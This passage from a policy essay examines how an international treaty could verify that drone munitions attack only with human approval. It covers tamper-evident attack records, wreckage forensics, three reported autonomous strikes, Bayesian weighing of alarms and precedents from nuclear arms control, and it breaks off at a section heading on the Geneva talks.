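The organisation could also keep accounts of the weapons, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon. If an army had received 10,000 munitions, had 4,000 left and held attack records for 4,500, it would have to explain the other 1,500. Many of them might have crashed or been jammed. Kallenborn observes that Russia and Ukraine need so many drones because they lose so many. An army could easily hide 200 forbidden attacks among 1,500 munitions that it reported as lost.

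A better approach would be to make an unrecorded attack physically difficult. In the specimen munition, the checkpoint could arm the warhead only if the operator's approval came with a UFI from a registered glass box. An army could then avoid the record only by altering the munition or using one it had not declared.

### Destroyed munitions and lost links

Under Altmann's arrangement for weapons that destroy themselves, the control station computes both hashes, so the munition's data first pass through the owner's computers, which could alter or invent them. This is a weaker safeguard than on a drone that returns, where the weapon's glass box is separate from the console's and a cheat has to make the two records agree. A security chip in the munition could prevent such tampering by signing the data before sending them. Altmann says only that the rules for such weapons still need to be worked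 out.

Jamming causes more trouble. The console's UFI on the weapon is supposed to prove that the link was working at the time of the attack, but the specimen clause lets a munition strike up to 20 minutes after the approval, even if it has lost the link. Suppose jamming stops 30 per cent of an honest army's munitions from sending their last picture. Of 10,000 strikes, 3,000 would then have only the console's half of the record, which shows that an operator approved a truck but not that the munition followed it. A dishonest army could switch off its transmitters and blame enemy jamming.

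The parties could require a munition to send its final message before it strikes. This would close the gap but let the enemy prevent the strike by jamming the radio link. The time limit is less of a problem, since the checkpoint enforces it with or without a link.

### Two hundred thousand strikes a month

Altmann argues that the technical hurdle is low because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. Ukraine shows that this is possible even for cheap drones used in very large numbers. According to its defence minister, Ukraine made 819,737 verified drone strikes in 2025, all documented on video (Petriv, *Ukraine’s Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025, Defense Minister Says*, 2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted about 105,800 more in January 2026 and 200,218 in June (*Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*,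 2026). Soldiers record each result in a combat system called DELTA, and a fund under the Ministry of Digital Transformation checks it, according to the defence ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026).

Storage would not be an obstacle. A 32-byte hash and an 8-byte timestamp for every strike in June would take up 8 megabytes. If each original held 150 megabytes of video, a year of strikes at June's rate would come to about 360 terabytes, which fits on fifteen large hard disks.

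The Ukrainian records are a poor guide to how honest reporting would be under such a system. Units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, which gives them a strong reason to upload successes but no reason to upload a strike on the wrong vehicle. The figures also count only verified strikes, not every attack that soldiers launched. Ukraine does the checking itself, with no sign of an outside auditor.

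Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is less obvious for a $500 drone, but probably still right. If a glass box cost $20, fitting one to each of two million drones would cost $40 million. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that Ukraine awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, with the largest share going to first-person-view drones, which are small drones that a pilot steers through a video headset.

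Inspection is the bigger difficulty. Inspectors cannot periodically examine two million boxes, and many of the consoles are close to the front. They would have to sample the consoles, each of which controls many drones over its life, and rely on Altmann's secure channel for the rest.

The United Nations' advisory board on disarmament saw a diagram of the scheme in 2014, but as of December 2026 there seems to be no public prototype or trial of it, or any published criticism specifically of it. Altmann wants engineers to develop the glass boxes and test them in simulations. He then wants states to test the hardware together, as Norway and the United Kingdom did with their information barrier.

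Governments have moved a little towards keeping records for their own use. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require the Pentagon's autonomous weapons to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions for review after an attack, "to the maximum extent practicable". It provides for briefings to Congress but not for foreign auditors. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS leaves investigations to each state and does not require anyone to record an attack.

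States could go further without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they could deposit hashes of their recordings with a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. An army that already stores video of its strikes could start almost at once, and would then have evidence if an enemy falsely accused it.

### Staged records and late ones

A dishonest army could also record every attack but make the records misleading. Its software would choose the targets while a soldier at the console pressed the button whenever a light came on. The time stamps would be in the right order, the key would be in its slot and the hash would match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a similar recorder for civilian AI programs, claims only that the recorder can show that a record existed and has not changed. The paper lists unclear human approvals and mismatches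 between approved and executed actions among the threats that such a system faces.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and claim only that the evidence can be made difficult to forge. They are probably right about forgery after the event, since the army would have only moments to produce a false video before the glass box hashed it. Staging the scene live is easier. The organisation's best chance of exposing a staged scene is to compare many records, which might show one key in use at two consoles at the same moment, or an operator who appears to work for thirty hours without a break. Interviews with randomly chosen operators would also help. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically, so nobody knows yet how well any of this would work.

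The organisation would also see the evidence late. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer affect the fighting. At June's rate, Ukraine would carry out 2.4 million strikes in a year. If an army used a forbidden program to win a short war, the organisation would discover this only after the war ended, too late to meet Nitze's test of detecting a violation in time to respond. The delay does less harm in a long war, because the organisation can open last year's records while this year's attacks continue.

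A year may also be too short for the owner, because an old video can still show an enemy how well a drone's camera works at night. The two sides could shorten the wait for some checks by letting the organisation examine the UFIs as they arrive. It can count entries, compare time stamps and look for missing halves without seeing any video.

### A recorded approval and a real judgement

An operator may approve a target without thinking about it, even if the record of the attack is complete and honest. The Alva Myrdal Centre describes a strike on a school that had been in civilian use for more than ten years. The algorithm had no information about this, and neither, in effect, did the people who deferred to it while working at the speed of the machine. An audit of such an attack could still find that an accountable officer had genuinely approved it at the correct time.

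The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark developed with 49 practitioners and experts, distinguishes genuine human agency from nominal agency. It defines agency as the ability to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can change how people use the system. A black box records how long the operator had to decide, but little of the operator's understanding, which depends on training.

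Auditors can learn more from patterns across many decisions than from any single one. Suppose the software wrongly marks 5 per cent of the vehicles it proposes as targets. A careful operator who noticed every error would reject about 20 of 400 proposals, and the chance that all 400 were correct is less than one in 800 million. An operator who approved all 400 was therefore almost certainly not checking. But the scheme records only attacks, so it would omit rejected proposals. To make this comparison possible, the black box would have to store every proposal, including those the operator rejected. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* argues more generally that logging can support human oversight but cannot satisfy the duty by itself.

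Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. They also suggest that the operator should have to act twice, once to select the target and again to start the attack.

Examiners could test part of this standard with the stored pictures. They could remove the software's labels and ask experienced officers from neutral countries to say what each picture shows, with no time limit. If the officers could not tell an army truck from a farmer's, the operator could not have done so in a few seconds. This test would reveal approvals that could not have been based on the picture. It would not have helped at the school, because a picture of a building does not necessarily show who is inside. Examiners would also need to know what other information the commander had and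 whether anyone had looked at it.

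## Finding evidence without the other side's cooperation

An audit of attack records can cover only the records the army hands over. If the army left out a strike, or its government never joined the treaty, other states have to rely on what they can watch, intercept or recover from the ground. Kallenborn and Plichta's *Sherlock Drone*, an article in the journal of the British defence think tank RUSI, presents the forensic study of drones as an important new method for national security and law enforcement. Kallenborn later drew on it to list signs that a weapon may have acted without an operator. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, and some of these explanations are very common.

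### Watching the attack

A program can react faster than a person. People need about a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, and the radio link to a drone adds delay. If a truck came out from behind a barn and a circling drone turned towards it a tenth of a second later, an operator could not have ordered the turn. Kallenborn suggests that suitable sensors could record such reactions. An ordinary video camera taking 30 pictures a second would be fast enough. But the observer has to know when the truck came into the drone's view. If the drone's camera picked it up five metres earlier than the observer did, and the truck was moving at 10 metres per second, an operator would have had an extra half-second to react.

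A fast reaction, even if measured well, shows only that software was steering the drone, not that it chose the target. The operator may have chosen the truck minutes earlier and left the drone to follow it. Meduza describes all large-scale use of machine vision in the war in Ukraine so far as working this way. Speed is therefore weak evidence that software chose the target, unless the drone turned towards something no operator could have seen earlier. A slow reaction does not point to a human either, because a programmer can add a half-second pause.

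Kallenborn also doubts that people could control hundreds of drones at once. They could not steer that many, but approving targets takes much less work. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each target could approve 40 within the specimen clause's 20 minutes, so eight operators could cover an attack by 300 drones, even if all the drones struck in the same minute. Drones that follow routes stored before take-off need even less attention, and Kallenborn notes that arms controllers have shown little concern about those. The number of drones alone is weak evidence, but an investigator can use it to work out how many operators the owner should be able to name.

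An investigator can largely rule out stored routes if the drones respond to events. For example, the first drone might destroy a radar and the three behind it then turn towards another. Operators could have redirected them by radio, so the investigator also needs to know whether the drones were in contact with anyone. A defender could run a crude test by towing an inflatable tank into the open after the drones had taken off. If drones without a working link turned towards it, neither stored coordinates nor an operator watching the scene could explain the turn. This would be strong evidence that the software was selecting targets, although the owner could still argue that the drones had lost sight of an approved tank and mistaken the decoy for it.

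A drone's radio silence is hard to interpret because a person may still be controlling it. A drone that only receives commands transmits nothing. If the operator needs to see through its camera, the drone can send the picture back along an optical fibre that it unreels behind it, as many drones in Ukraine do.

### Examining the wreck

Armies lose so many drones that investigators have plenty to examine. A drone's memory may hold flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. Organisations that trace weapons, such as Conflict Armament Research, can identify the parts and where they came from.

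Kallenborn regards a drone that seems unable to receive commands as strong evidence of autonomy. The investigator first has to be sure that the crash did not destroy a receiver and that the drone had no fibre-optic cable. Even then, two innocent explanations remain: the drone may have flown to fixed coordinates, or an operator may have approved its target before launch.

An investigator can use the numbers in the specimen clause to prove a breach without reading any code. Suppose radar tracked a munition that had no receiver for 50 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour. The munition was in the air for at least 30 minutes, so any approval from before the launch had expired at least 10 minutes before impact, and the munition could not have received a new one.

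Processors are less informative. Kallenborn treats the presence of an AI chip as inconclusive but its absence as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy. The inference from absence is doubtful because some Russian drones run machine vision on cheap general-purpose boards. It is sound only if the investigator finds no processor able to run a recognition network, or no camera or other sensor that could detect a target.

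The best evidence is the software, and the owner can make it hard to obtain. Military drones may encrypt their memory or destroy themselves, and Kallenborn points out that investigators lack the reference copies that are often available for commercial models. The wreck is also usually in the enemy's hands. Anyone who can read an unencrypted memory can probably write to it as well, and could plant a list of forbidden targets before showing the drone to the press. A drone with secure start-up would check its software for the owner's digital signature. That signature offers some protection against tampering, because nobody else could alter the software and keep the signature valid.

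### Orders, tests, purchases and informants

National technical means can collect evidence that never leaves the other side's territory. Kallenborn mentions intercepted orders and plans, and adds that an army has to fit any autonomous weapon into its doctrine and training. An order to release drones over an area with their links switched off would be stronger evidence than anything the drones did, because it would reveal what the commander intended. But the order might be part of an exercise, or the sender might have wanted the enemy to hear it. A government that intercepts such an order may also refuse to publish it, since the other side would then change its codes. Training is weaker evidence, because soldiers who practise marking out areas to search instead of picking targets may be preparing for a weapon their army does not yet have.

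Satellite images can show that somebody rearranges rows of target vehicles on a test range between flights. But engineers would use the same vehicles to test a program that follows a target an operator has chosen, so the images reveal little about who chooses the target without a record of the radio traffic during the flights. People can also hide their activity from satellites. In Libya, United Nations investigators (2021) found that crews delivering weapons by ship stopped unloading during the 90 minutes of each day when commercial satellites could see them, or unloaded only at night. Crews also stacked containers to block the view.

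Purchases are easier to trace than code, but they show only what a state could build. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes markings on the Jetson Orin computer that Ukrainian intelligence found in a new Russian cruise missile. The markings date the computer to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions. The date is good evidence that restricted hardware still reaches Russia, but the computer is weak evidence of autonomous targeting because robot makers buy the same module. A contract to label a million pictures of military vehicles would be stronger evidence of such targeting, though the buyer might want them for software that only advises an operator.

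An informant can supply evidence that satellites cannot, such as the code or the instruction to install it. But the informant may have seen only a prototype that never left the laboratory, or may exaggerate because of a grievance. Testimony alone therefore justifies asking questions but not much more. The evidence is far stronger if the informant brings a copy of the program with the owner's valid digital signature. This would show that somebody with the owner's key had approved the program, though not that a drone had run it. Few engineers will risk informing without protection, so a treaty could give them a confidential way to contact the treaty organisation.

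Public statements are easy to collect. According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. An official's admission about their own side deserves more weight than an accusation against the enemy, but the official may still be boasting.

### Three attacks in which software may have chosen the target

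Investigators and journalists have described at least three attacks of this kind, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that explodes near its target | Ten Ukrainian quadcopters | Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone |
| Main source of the evidence | Unclear; the panel's sources include confidential military ones | The drones' maker | Ukrainian officers and investigators |
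| Published examination of the decision logic | None | None | Ukrainian experts described the code |
| Deaths | Not established | At least two soldiers, reportedly | Three civilians |
| Time until the claim became public | About a year | About two years | Seven weeks |

### Libya: a claim without details

The claim about the Kargu-2 comes from the United Nations panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. After March 2020, the Tripoli government's forces pursued retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" these troops, and that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

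The passage describes how people had programmed the weapons, but it does not link any particular strike to a Kargu-2 or give a date or place for one. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone while operating unsupervised. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* adds that the panel did not establish whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode.

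A footnote lists the sources for that whole part of the report. They include confidential military sources, reports from the United Nations mission in Libya, two published analyses and social media. A reader cannot tell which of them supports the claim about autonomy.

The panel gave much more detail about ships. It listed 12 warning signs of arms smuggling, such as frequent name changes or a tracking signal that stops, and treated a ship as suspect only if it showed several of them. The freighter *Bana*, for example, switched off its tracking for about three days on a stretch that should have taken less than 13 hours. The panel had less reason to examine the Kargu-2's software as thoroughly, because supplying the drone broke the embargo whether or not it chose its own targets.

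Turkey's denials are not much more informative. EurAsian Times reports that the chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, said an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel until the last moment. He said the drone uses autonomous technology only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. That ability to distinguish targets is most of what a targeting program needs, so his denial depends on whether an operator really has to press the button. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* says that Ismail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the attack but conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field".

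Better access might not have settled the matter. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* suggests the drones may simply have locked onto targets and followed them with their cameras, somewhat as a heat-seeking missile does. UNIDIR also warns that even opening such a drone does not always show what it can do.

### Bakhmut: the maker's word

On 10 June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public the claim that ten Ukrainian drones had autonomously killed soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

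AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. If this is right, no operator could have chosen the targets during the search, but the drones also sent back no pictures of what they attacked, so somebody must have established the deaths in another way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly considers it impossible to verify, even afterwards, what jammed drones behind enemy lines saw or targeted. Any wreckage near Bakhmut probably ended up with the Russians, who were better placed than anyone to examine it.

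Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because officially it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. A manufacturer may gain customers from such a story, but Kokhanovskyy was speaking at an event held by his own country's embassy and describing something his country officially rejects, which makes it less likely that he invented the whole test. His account is decent evidence that the test took place but poor evidence about the details, including who in the armed forces authorised it.

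### Zaporizhzhia: code from a wreck

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had much better material because some of the Russian drones had failed to explode. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that they could read modules from the attack and from intact test drones. Before 6 July, Ukraine had also found wreckage with a camera, a small computer and no antenna. It says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May.

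The computer held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. A drone that navigated this way to fixed coordinates would also need a camera and a capable computer, and would not need an antenna. The evidence for autonomous targeting therefore came from the code, which included a list of objects to attack.

The drone's target in its last seconds is less certain, because it never reached the propane tanks that the Ukrainians believe it was looking for. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A log of the labels and scores from the end of the flight could show what the drone had selected, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one.

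Outsiders confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Nvidia identified it from the photographs as a Jetson Orin, and said that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot trace them once they reach resellers. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian experts, whose country is at war with Russia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and reports in other outlets relied on the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm it.

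This evidence is still the best from the three cases, and probably good enough to conclude that Russia had built a drone able to select targets by itself. Whether this flight would have broken the specimen clause depends partly on its length. If radar operators had tracked the drone for more than 20 minutes, an approval given before launch could not still have been valid at impact.

### Using outside evidence in a treaty

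The published evidence in these cases would justify an inquiry but not a finding that a state had broken the specimen clause. A treaty should therefore require much less evidence to open an inquiry than to find a violation. A wreck without a receiver, or a group of drones that changed course without radio contact, could be enough for the treaty organisation to request the attack records for that day. An unfounded request would create some work for an honest army, but a mistaken finding might bring sanctions.

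Armies would also have to keep their records long enough. The test near Bakhmut stayed out of the news for about two years, so if a rule had let armies delete records after one year, the records could have been gone before the news prompted a request.

The side that finds a wreck should have duties too. It could copy the drone's memory in front of neutral witnesses and send a hash of the copy to the treaty organisation within a day or two. The hash would reveal any later change, but not one the finder made before the witnesses arrived. If the treaty also required owners to sign their recognition software, the signature would reveal those earlier changes to the software. The drone writes its flight logs after the owner has signed the software, so a security chip on board would have to sign the logs to protect them. A cheating owner might leave a forbidden program unsigned and then accuse the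 finder of planting it.

Russia now knows that Ukrainian experts read its unencrypted modules, so it has a strong reason to encrypt future ones. A treaty could hardly forbid encryption, because it also stops an enemy from copying the software of a captured drone. The treaty could instead require the drone's owner to decrypt a recovered memory for the treaty organisation in a guarded room, without giving the finder a copy. If the owner refused, the organisation could widen the inquiry to other attacks by the same type of drone.

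## Reaching a finding from incomplete evidence

A treaty organisation would rarely have a single piece of evidence that proves whether a state broke a rule. Inspectors might find an unregistered program in a wreck's memory, for example, but the army might say the enemy planted it. Such an organisation is still hypothetical, because the CCW's conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nobody has measured how well inspections, audits or wreckage would expose a real army's cheating, so all the percentages below are illustrative.

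### Three breaches and the methods that could expose them

An owner could cheat on the specimen clause by giving its munitions a hidden autonomous mode, which attacks without approval but stays off until the owner activates it. It could install an unapproved update, meaning recognition software that it has neither registered nor submitted for the agreed tests. Or it could arrange approval in name only, for example by having a server sign approvals with an operator's key. An operator who approves an attack without looking does not break the clause as written.

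| Method | Hidden autonomous mode | Unapproved update | Approval in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing what can arm the warhead | Likely to catch it, if the mode bypasses the checkpoint | Unlikely | Possible, if a server can reach the signing key |
| Testing the software | Unlikely, if the trigger is secret | No, because the tests covered another version | No |
| Hashes and attestation | No, if the approved version already contained the mode | Likely, if the reading comes from the running software | No |
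| Auditing attack records | Only after the owner has used the mode | Possible, if the recorded hash is genuine | Possible, from patterns across many approvals |
| Wreckage and observation | Mostly after the owner has used the mode | Possible, if investigators can read the memory | Unlikely |
| Informants and interviews | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Only people who know about the cheating could expose all three breaches at any time, and the chance that one of them will depends heavily on how many there are. If each had a 2 per cent chance of informing in a given year, a secret shared by 300 people would almost certainly come out that year, but one shared by five would have about a 10 per cent chance of doing so. A few programmers could write a hidden mode. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that whistleblower schemes can help in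 open settings such as academic research but not in regulating armed forces, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

### Combining several methods

Suppose an army installs an unapproved update, and that over a year wreckage has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it, attestation 50 per cent and an audit of attack records 40 per cent. The update stays secret only if all three methods miss it. If they succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one exposes it is

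1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.79.

Three mediocre methods together thus give a fairly good chance of detection. Harack and colleagues make the same calculation for two methods. If a cheat could evade one method 20 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time, it would have a 1 per cent chance of evading both. They stress that this holds only if the methods' weaknesses are independent.

The three methods may not be independent for the specimen munition. Attestation and the audit could both rely on signatures from the same security chip. An owner who had copied the chip's private key could forge both, leaving inspectors with only the wreckage, which gives a 30 per cent chance of detection. If inspectors thought there was a one in four chance that the owner had the key, the chance of detection would fall from 79 to about 67 per cent. Adding a fourth method that relied on the same chip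 would not fix this. Using different chips, from different makers, for attestation and for the attack records would be a cheaper improvement.

Informants and interviews have a similar weakness, because a small group of loyal engineers could defeat both.

### What one alarm is worth

An alarm might be a hash that does not match or a strike with no record. To interpret it, inspectors need to know how often honest armies set off alarms and how likely a violation was in the first place. Suppose they initially put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, and that their checks raise an alarm for 80 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of honest armies. Out of 1,000 armies in this position, 100 would be violators, of which 80 would set off an alarm. So would 45 of the 900 honest ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

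P(violation | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.64.

An alarm raises the chance of a violation from 10 to 64 per cent. That justifies questions and a closer inspection but not a public finding, because more than a third of such alarms would involve armies that were complying. If the checks raise no alarm, the chance of a violation falls to about 2 per cent.

A second alarm with an independent cause would raise the chance of a violation from 64 per cent to 97. A second alarm from the same faulty sensor, or from another agency repeating the same informant's story, would add nothing. A refusal to cooperate is also evidence. If violators were four times as likely as honest armies to refuse an inspection, a refusal after the first alarm would raise the chance of a violation from 64 per cent to 88. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that an uncooperative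 state is hiding something, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. But honest armies also have strong reasons to refuse inspections of targeting software, so a refusal may be weaker evidence there.

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If wreckage, attestation and the audit each produced false alarms for 5 per cent of honest armies, and these errors were independent, about 14 per cent of honest armies would face at least one false alarm. An organisation that treated any alarm from the three methods as a sign of cheating would be right only 38 per cent of the time.

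The initial 10 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation. A government that started at 1 per cent would end at 14 per cent after the same alarm, and one that started at 30 per cent would end at 87 per cent. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applies this kind of reasoning to arms inspections, acknowledges that data for setting such probabilities are hard to find in this field. When data are missing, politics tends to influence the estimate. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how mid-level American intelligence officials filtered reports to suit their superiors' views. In the 1970s these officials screened out ambiguous signs of Soviet cheating, and under President Reagan they read similar signs as proof of it.

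The treaty organisation could avoid part of this quarrel by reporting only the strength of the evidence. In the example, a violator is 16 times as likely as an honest army to trigger an alarm (0.8 / 0.05). Each government could multiply its own starting odds of a violation by 16, and the others could see whether it disputed the evidence or distrusted the accused.

### How sure is sure enough

The certainty required before acting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If *F* is the harm from a false accusation and *M* the harm from missing a real violation, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). For a formal finding that triggers sanctions, *F* might be nine times *M*, making the threshold 90 per cent. An unnecessary inquiry does much less harm, so *F* might be a quarter of *M*, making the threshold 20 per cent. The single alarm,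 at 64 per cent, would then justify an inquiry but not a finding.

*M* depends on the breach. By Nitze's test, one munition that destroys a bus is insignificant because it does not change the balance of forces, but under humanitarian law the same strike may be a serious violation with victims who are owed an answer. The records and the wreck will still exist in six months, so the organisation usually has time to establish the facts and can insist on strong evidence before it names the state responsible.

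Suppose that an army has 10,000 munitions with a hidden autonomous mode, which it plans to switch on by radio on the first day of a war. The mode matters to the balance of forces and to civilians, but it may leave no trace in peacetime. If it was already in the version that inspectors approved, the hashes match. The army has made no forbidden attacks, so there are no suspicious records or wrecks. If peacetime checks had a 10 per cent chance of detecting the mode and the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms, a year without an alarm would lower the estimated chance of a violation only from 10 to 9.5 per cent.

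SIPRI proposed that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to keep secret. It offered this as a working hypothesis, to stand until somebody gave a plausible counterexample. It mocked an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking sheds, since this would have taken years and involved a great many people. A software switch in a legal fleet looks like a plausible counterexample, because few people need to know about it besides its programmers and the commanders who plan for its use.

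States would therefore do better to make the switch harder to build, by requiring a checkpoint in every munition, than to wait for better evidence. The owner would then have to replace hardware in thousands of munitions or give a machine the signing keys, and inspectors can look for both. States could also limit the damage from a switch they failed to find. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that the nuclear treaties had no means of enforcement, so negotiators normally designed them to survive a significant violation and still leave time for a response. For drones, this would mean keeping air defences that could cope with an autonomous attack, even while the treaty was working.

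Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect check that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, and conclude that only the agreement's purpose can determine whether the other 20 per cent matters. If a check covered the same share of 10,000 munitions, 2,000 would escape it. That might be tolerable in a war where each side has a million drones, but not if the agreement is meant to prevent a surprise attack on a few airfields. Overall, the researchers judge the verifiability of regulations on AI-enabled weapons to be "very limited" today, and say it would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort.

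### Who makes the finding

In the American–Soviet treaties, each government judged the other's compliance for itself and raised its doubts in a joint commission. This arrangement suits two powers with satellites and large intelligence services. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described the United States as the only country that formally assessed whether others were keeping their arms control obligations. Most of the CCW's 128 parties could not make such assessments for drone software. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains that many countries depend on the organisations that carry out the agreements.

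A technical secretariat could hold the hashes, draw the audit samples and test new versions, and the same staff would apply the same standards to every state. It could also combine its own work with national intelligence. Baker describes how intelligence agencies voluntarily give tips to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors then investigate the suspect site. But a secretariat depends on governments for money and access, so it may be reluctant to accuse a powerful one.

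An independent panel of experts would be better placed to reach a finding, provided it shows its reasoning. The United Nations panel on Libya was independent, yet readers cannot tell what evidence supported its claim about the Kargu-2. Governments would have to decide how to respond to a finding, because only they can impose sanctions or leave the treaty. But they should not have to agree unanimously on the facts, because under a consensus rule like the CCW's, the accused state could block any finding against itself.

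It would probably work best for the secretariat to investigate, a panel to rule on disputed facts and the parties to choose the response. The early stages should usually be confidential. SIPRI explains that the atomic agency kept minor discrepancies quiet because it needed governments' cooperation, and because there were so many that naming the states would soon have lost its effect. Public accusations also tend to make officials protect a subordinate who has made a mistake. Secrecy is harder to defend once a strike has killed civilians, so in those cases the organisation could at least announce that it was investigating.

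### From a question to withdrawal

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings about large AI systems. Adapted to the specimen munition, with challenge inspection and withdrawal added, they might look like this:

| Response | Evidence that might justify it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | One anomaly, such as a missing record | The owner explains it by a deadline |
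| Focused investigation | An alarm that makes a violation more likely than not | Inspectors open more records and examine more munitions of that type |
| Challenge inspection | A second independent alarm, or no credible explanation | Inspectors arrive at short notice |
| Precautionary pause | Strong signs of a breach across the fleet | The owner stops using the suspect version during the inquiry |
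| Finding and penalties | Evidence that outsiders can check and no plausible innocent explanation | The owner corrects the breach and the parties impose penalties |
| Withdrawal | A serious breach that the owner will not correct | Another party leaves the treaty |

An army at war would probably refuse the pause unless it had an older, approved version to fall back on. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, to deter a state from committing many small violations that add up to a large one. Governments can also respond to a violation outside the treaty's procedures. National Institute for Public Policy (2021) lists inaction, a revised agreement, economic sanctions, a retaliatory breach and military action among the possible responses.

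Past disputes did not follow such a ladder closely, and military significance did not reliably predict how hard governments pressed. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar's military value questionable, but Washington raised the matter in the joint commission in 1983 and kept pressing. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1987 it let three members of Congress visit the site, and they confirmed that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it, partly because the dispute was endangering a new treaty on long-range missiles.

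The United States was much more lenient about a violation that mattered more militarily. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, but in 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several. Russia declared the result a new type, the RS-24, which let it deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have kept in service. A new type was supposed to look different, and because both sides wanted the treaty to continue, they agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container.

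They no longer had that common interest when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, or publicly describe the violation until November 2018. It showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public. It said Russia had tested the 9M729 to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and then deployed it on mobile ones. Russia apparently said the missile in the long-range test was a different one. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so nobody could go and compare the two missiles.

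Parties to a treaty on software could settle the equivalent question more easily if they had registered a hash for every version they tested. They could compare these hashes with that of the program in a fielded munition, and the accuser would not have to reveal intelligence sources. This would not help if one side had already lost interest in the treaty. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August, which also freed Russia from the ban. A state that left a treaty on decision logic would likewise free the violator from its limits and lose its own access to the other side's hashes and attack records.

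## What states have proposed in Geneva, and why inspection is resisted

At the 2026 talks in Geneva, delegates mostly argued about what counts as an autonomous weapon, what human control requires and whether to negotiate a treaty at all. They were far from creating a treaty organisation, and they left each state to check its own weapons for compliance, much as the CCW has done from the start.

### How the talks have dealt with compliance

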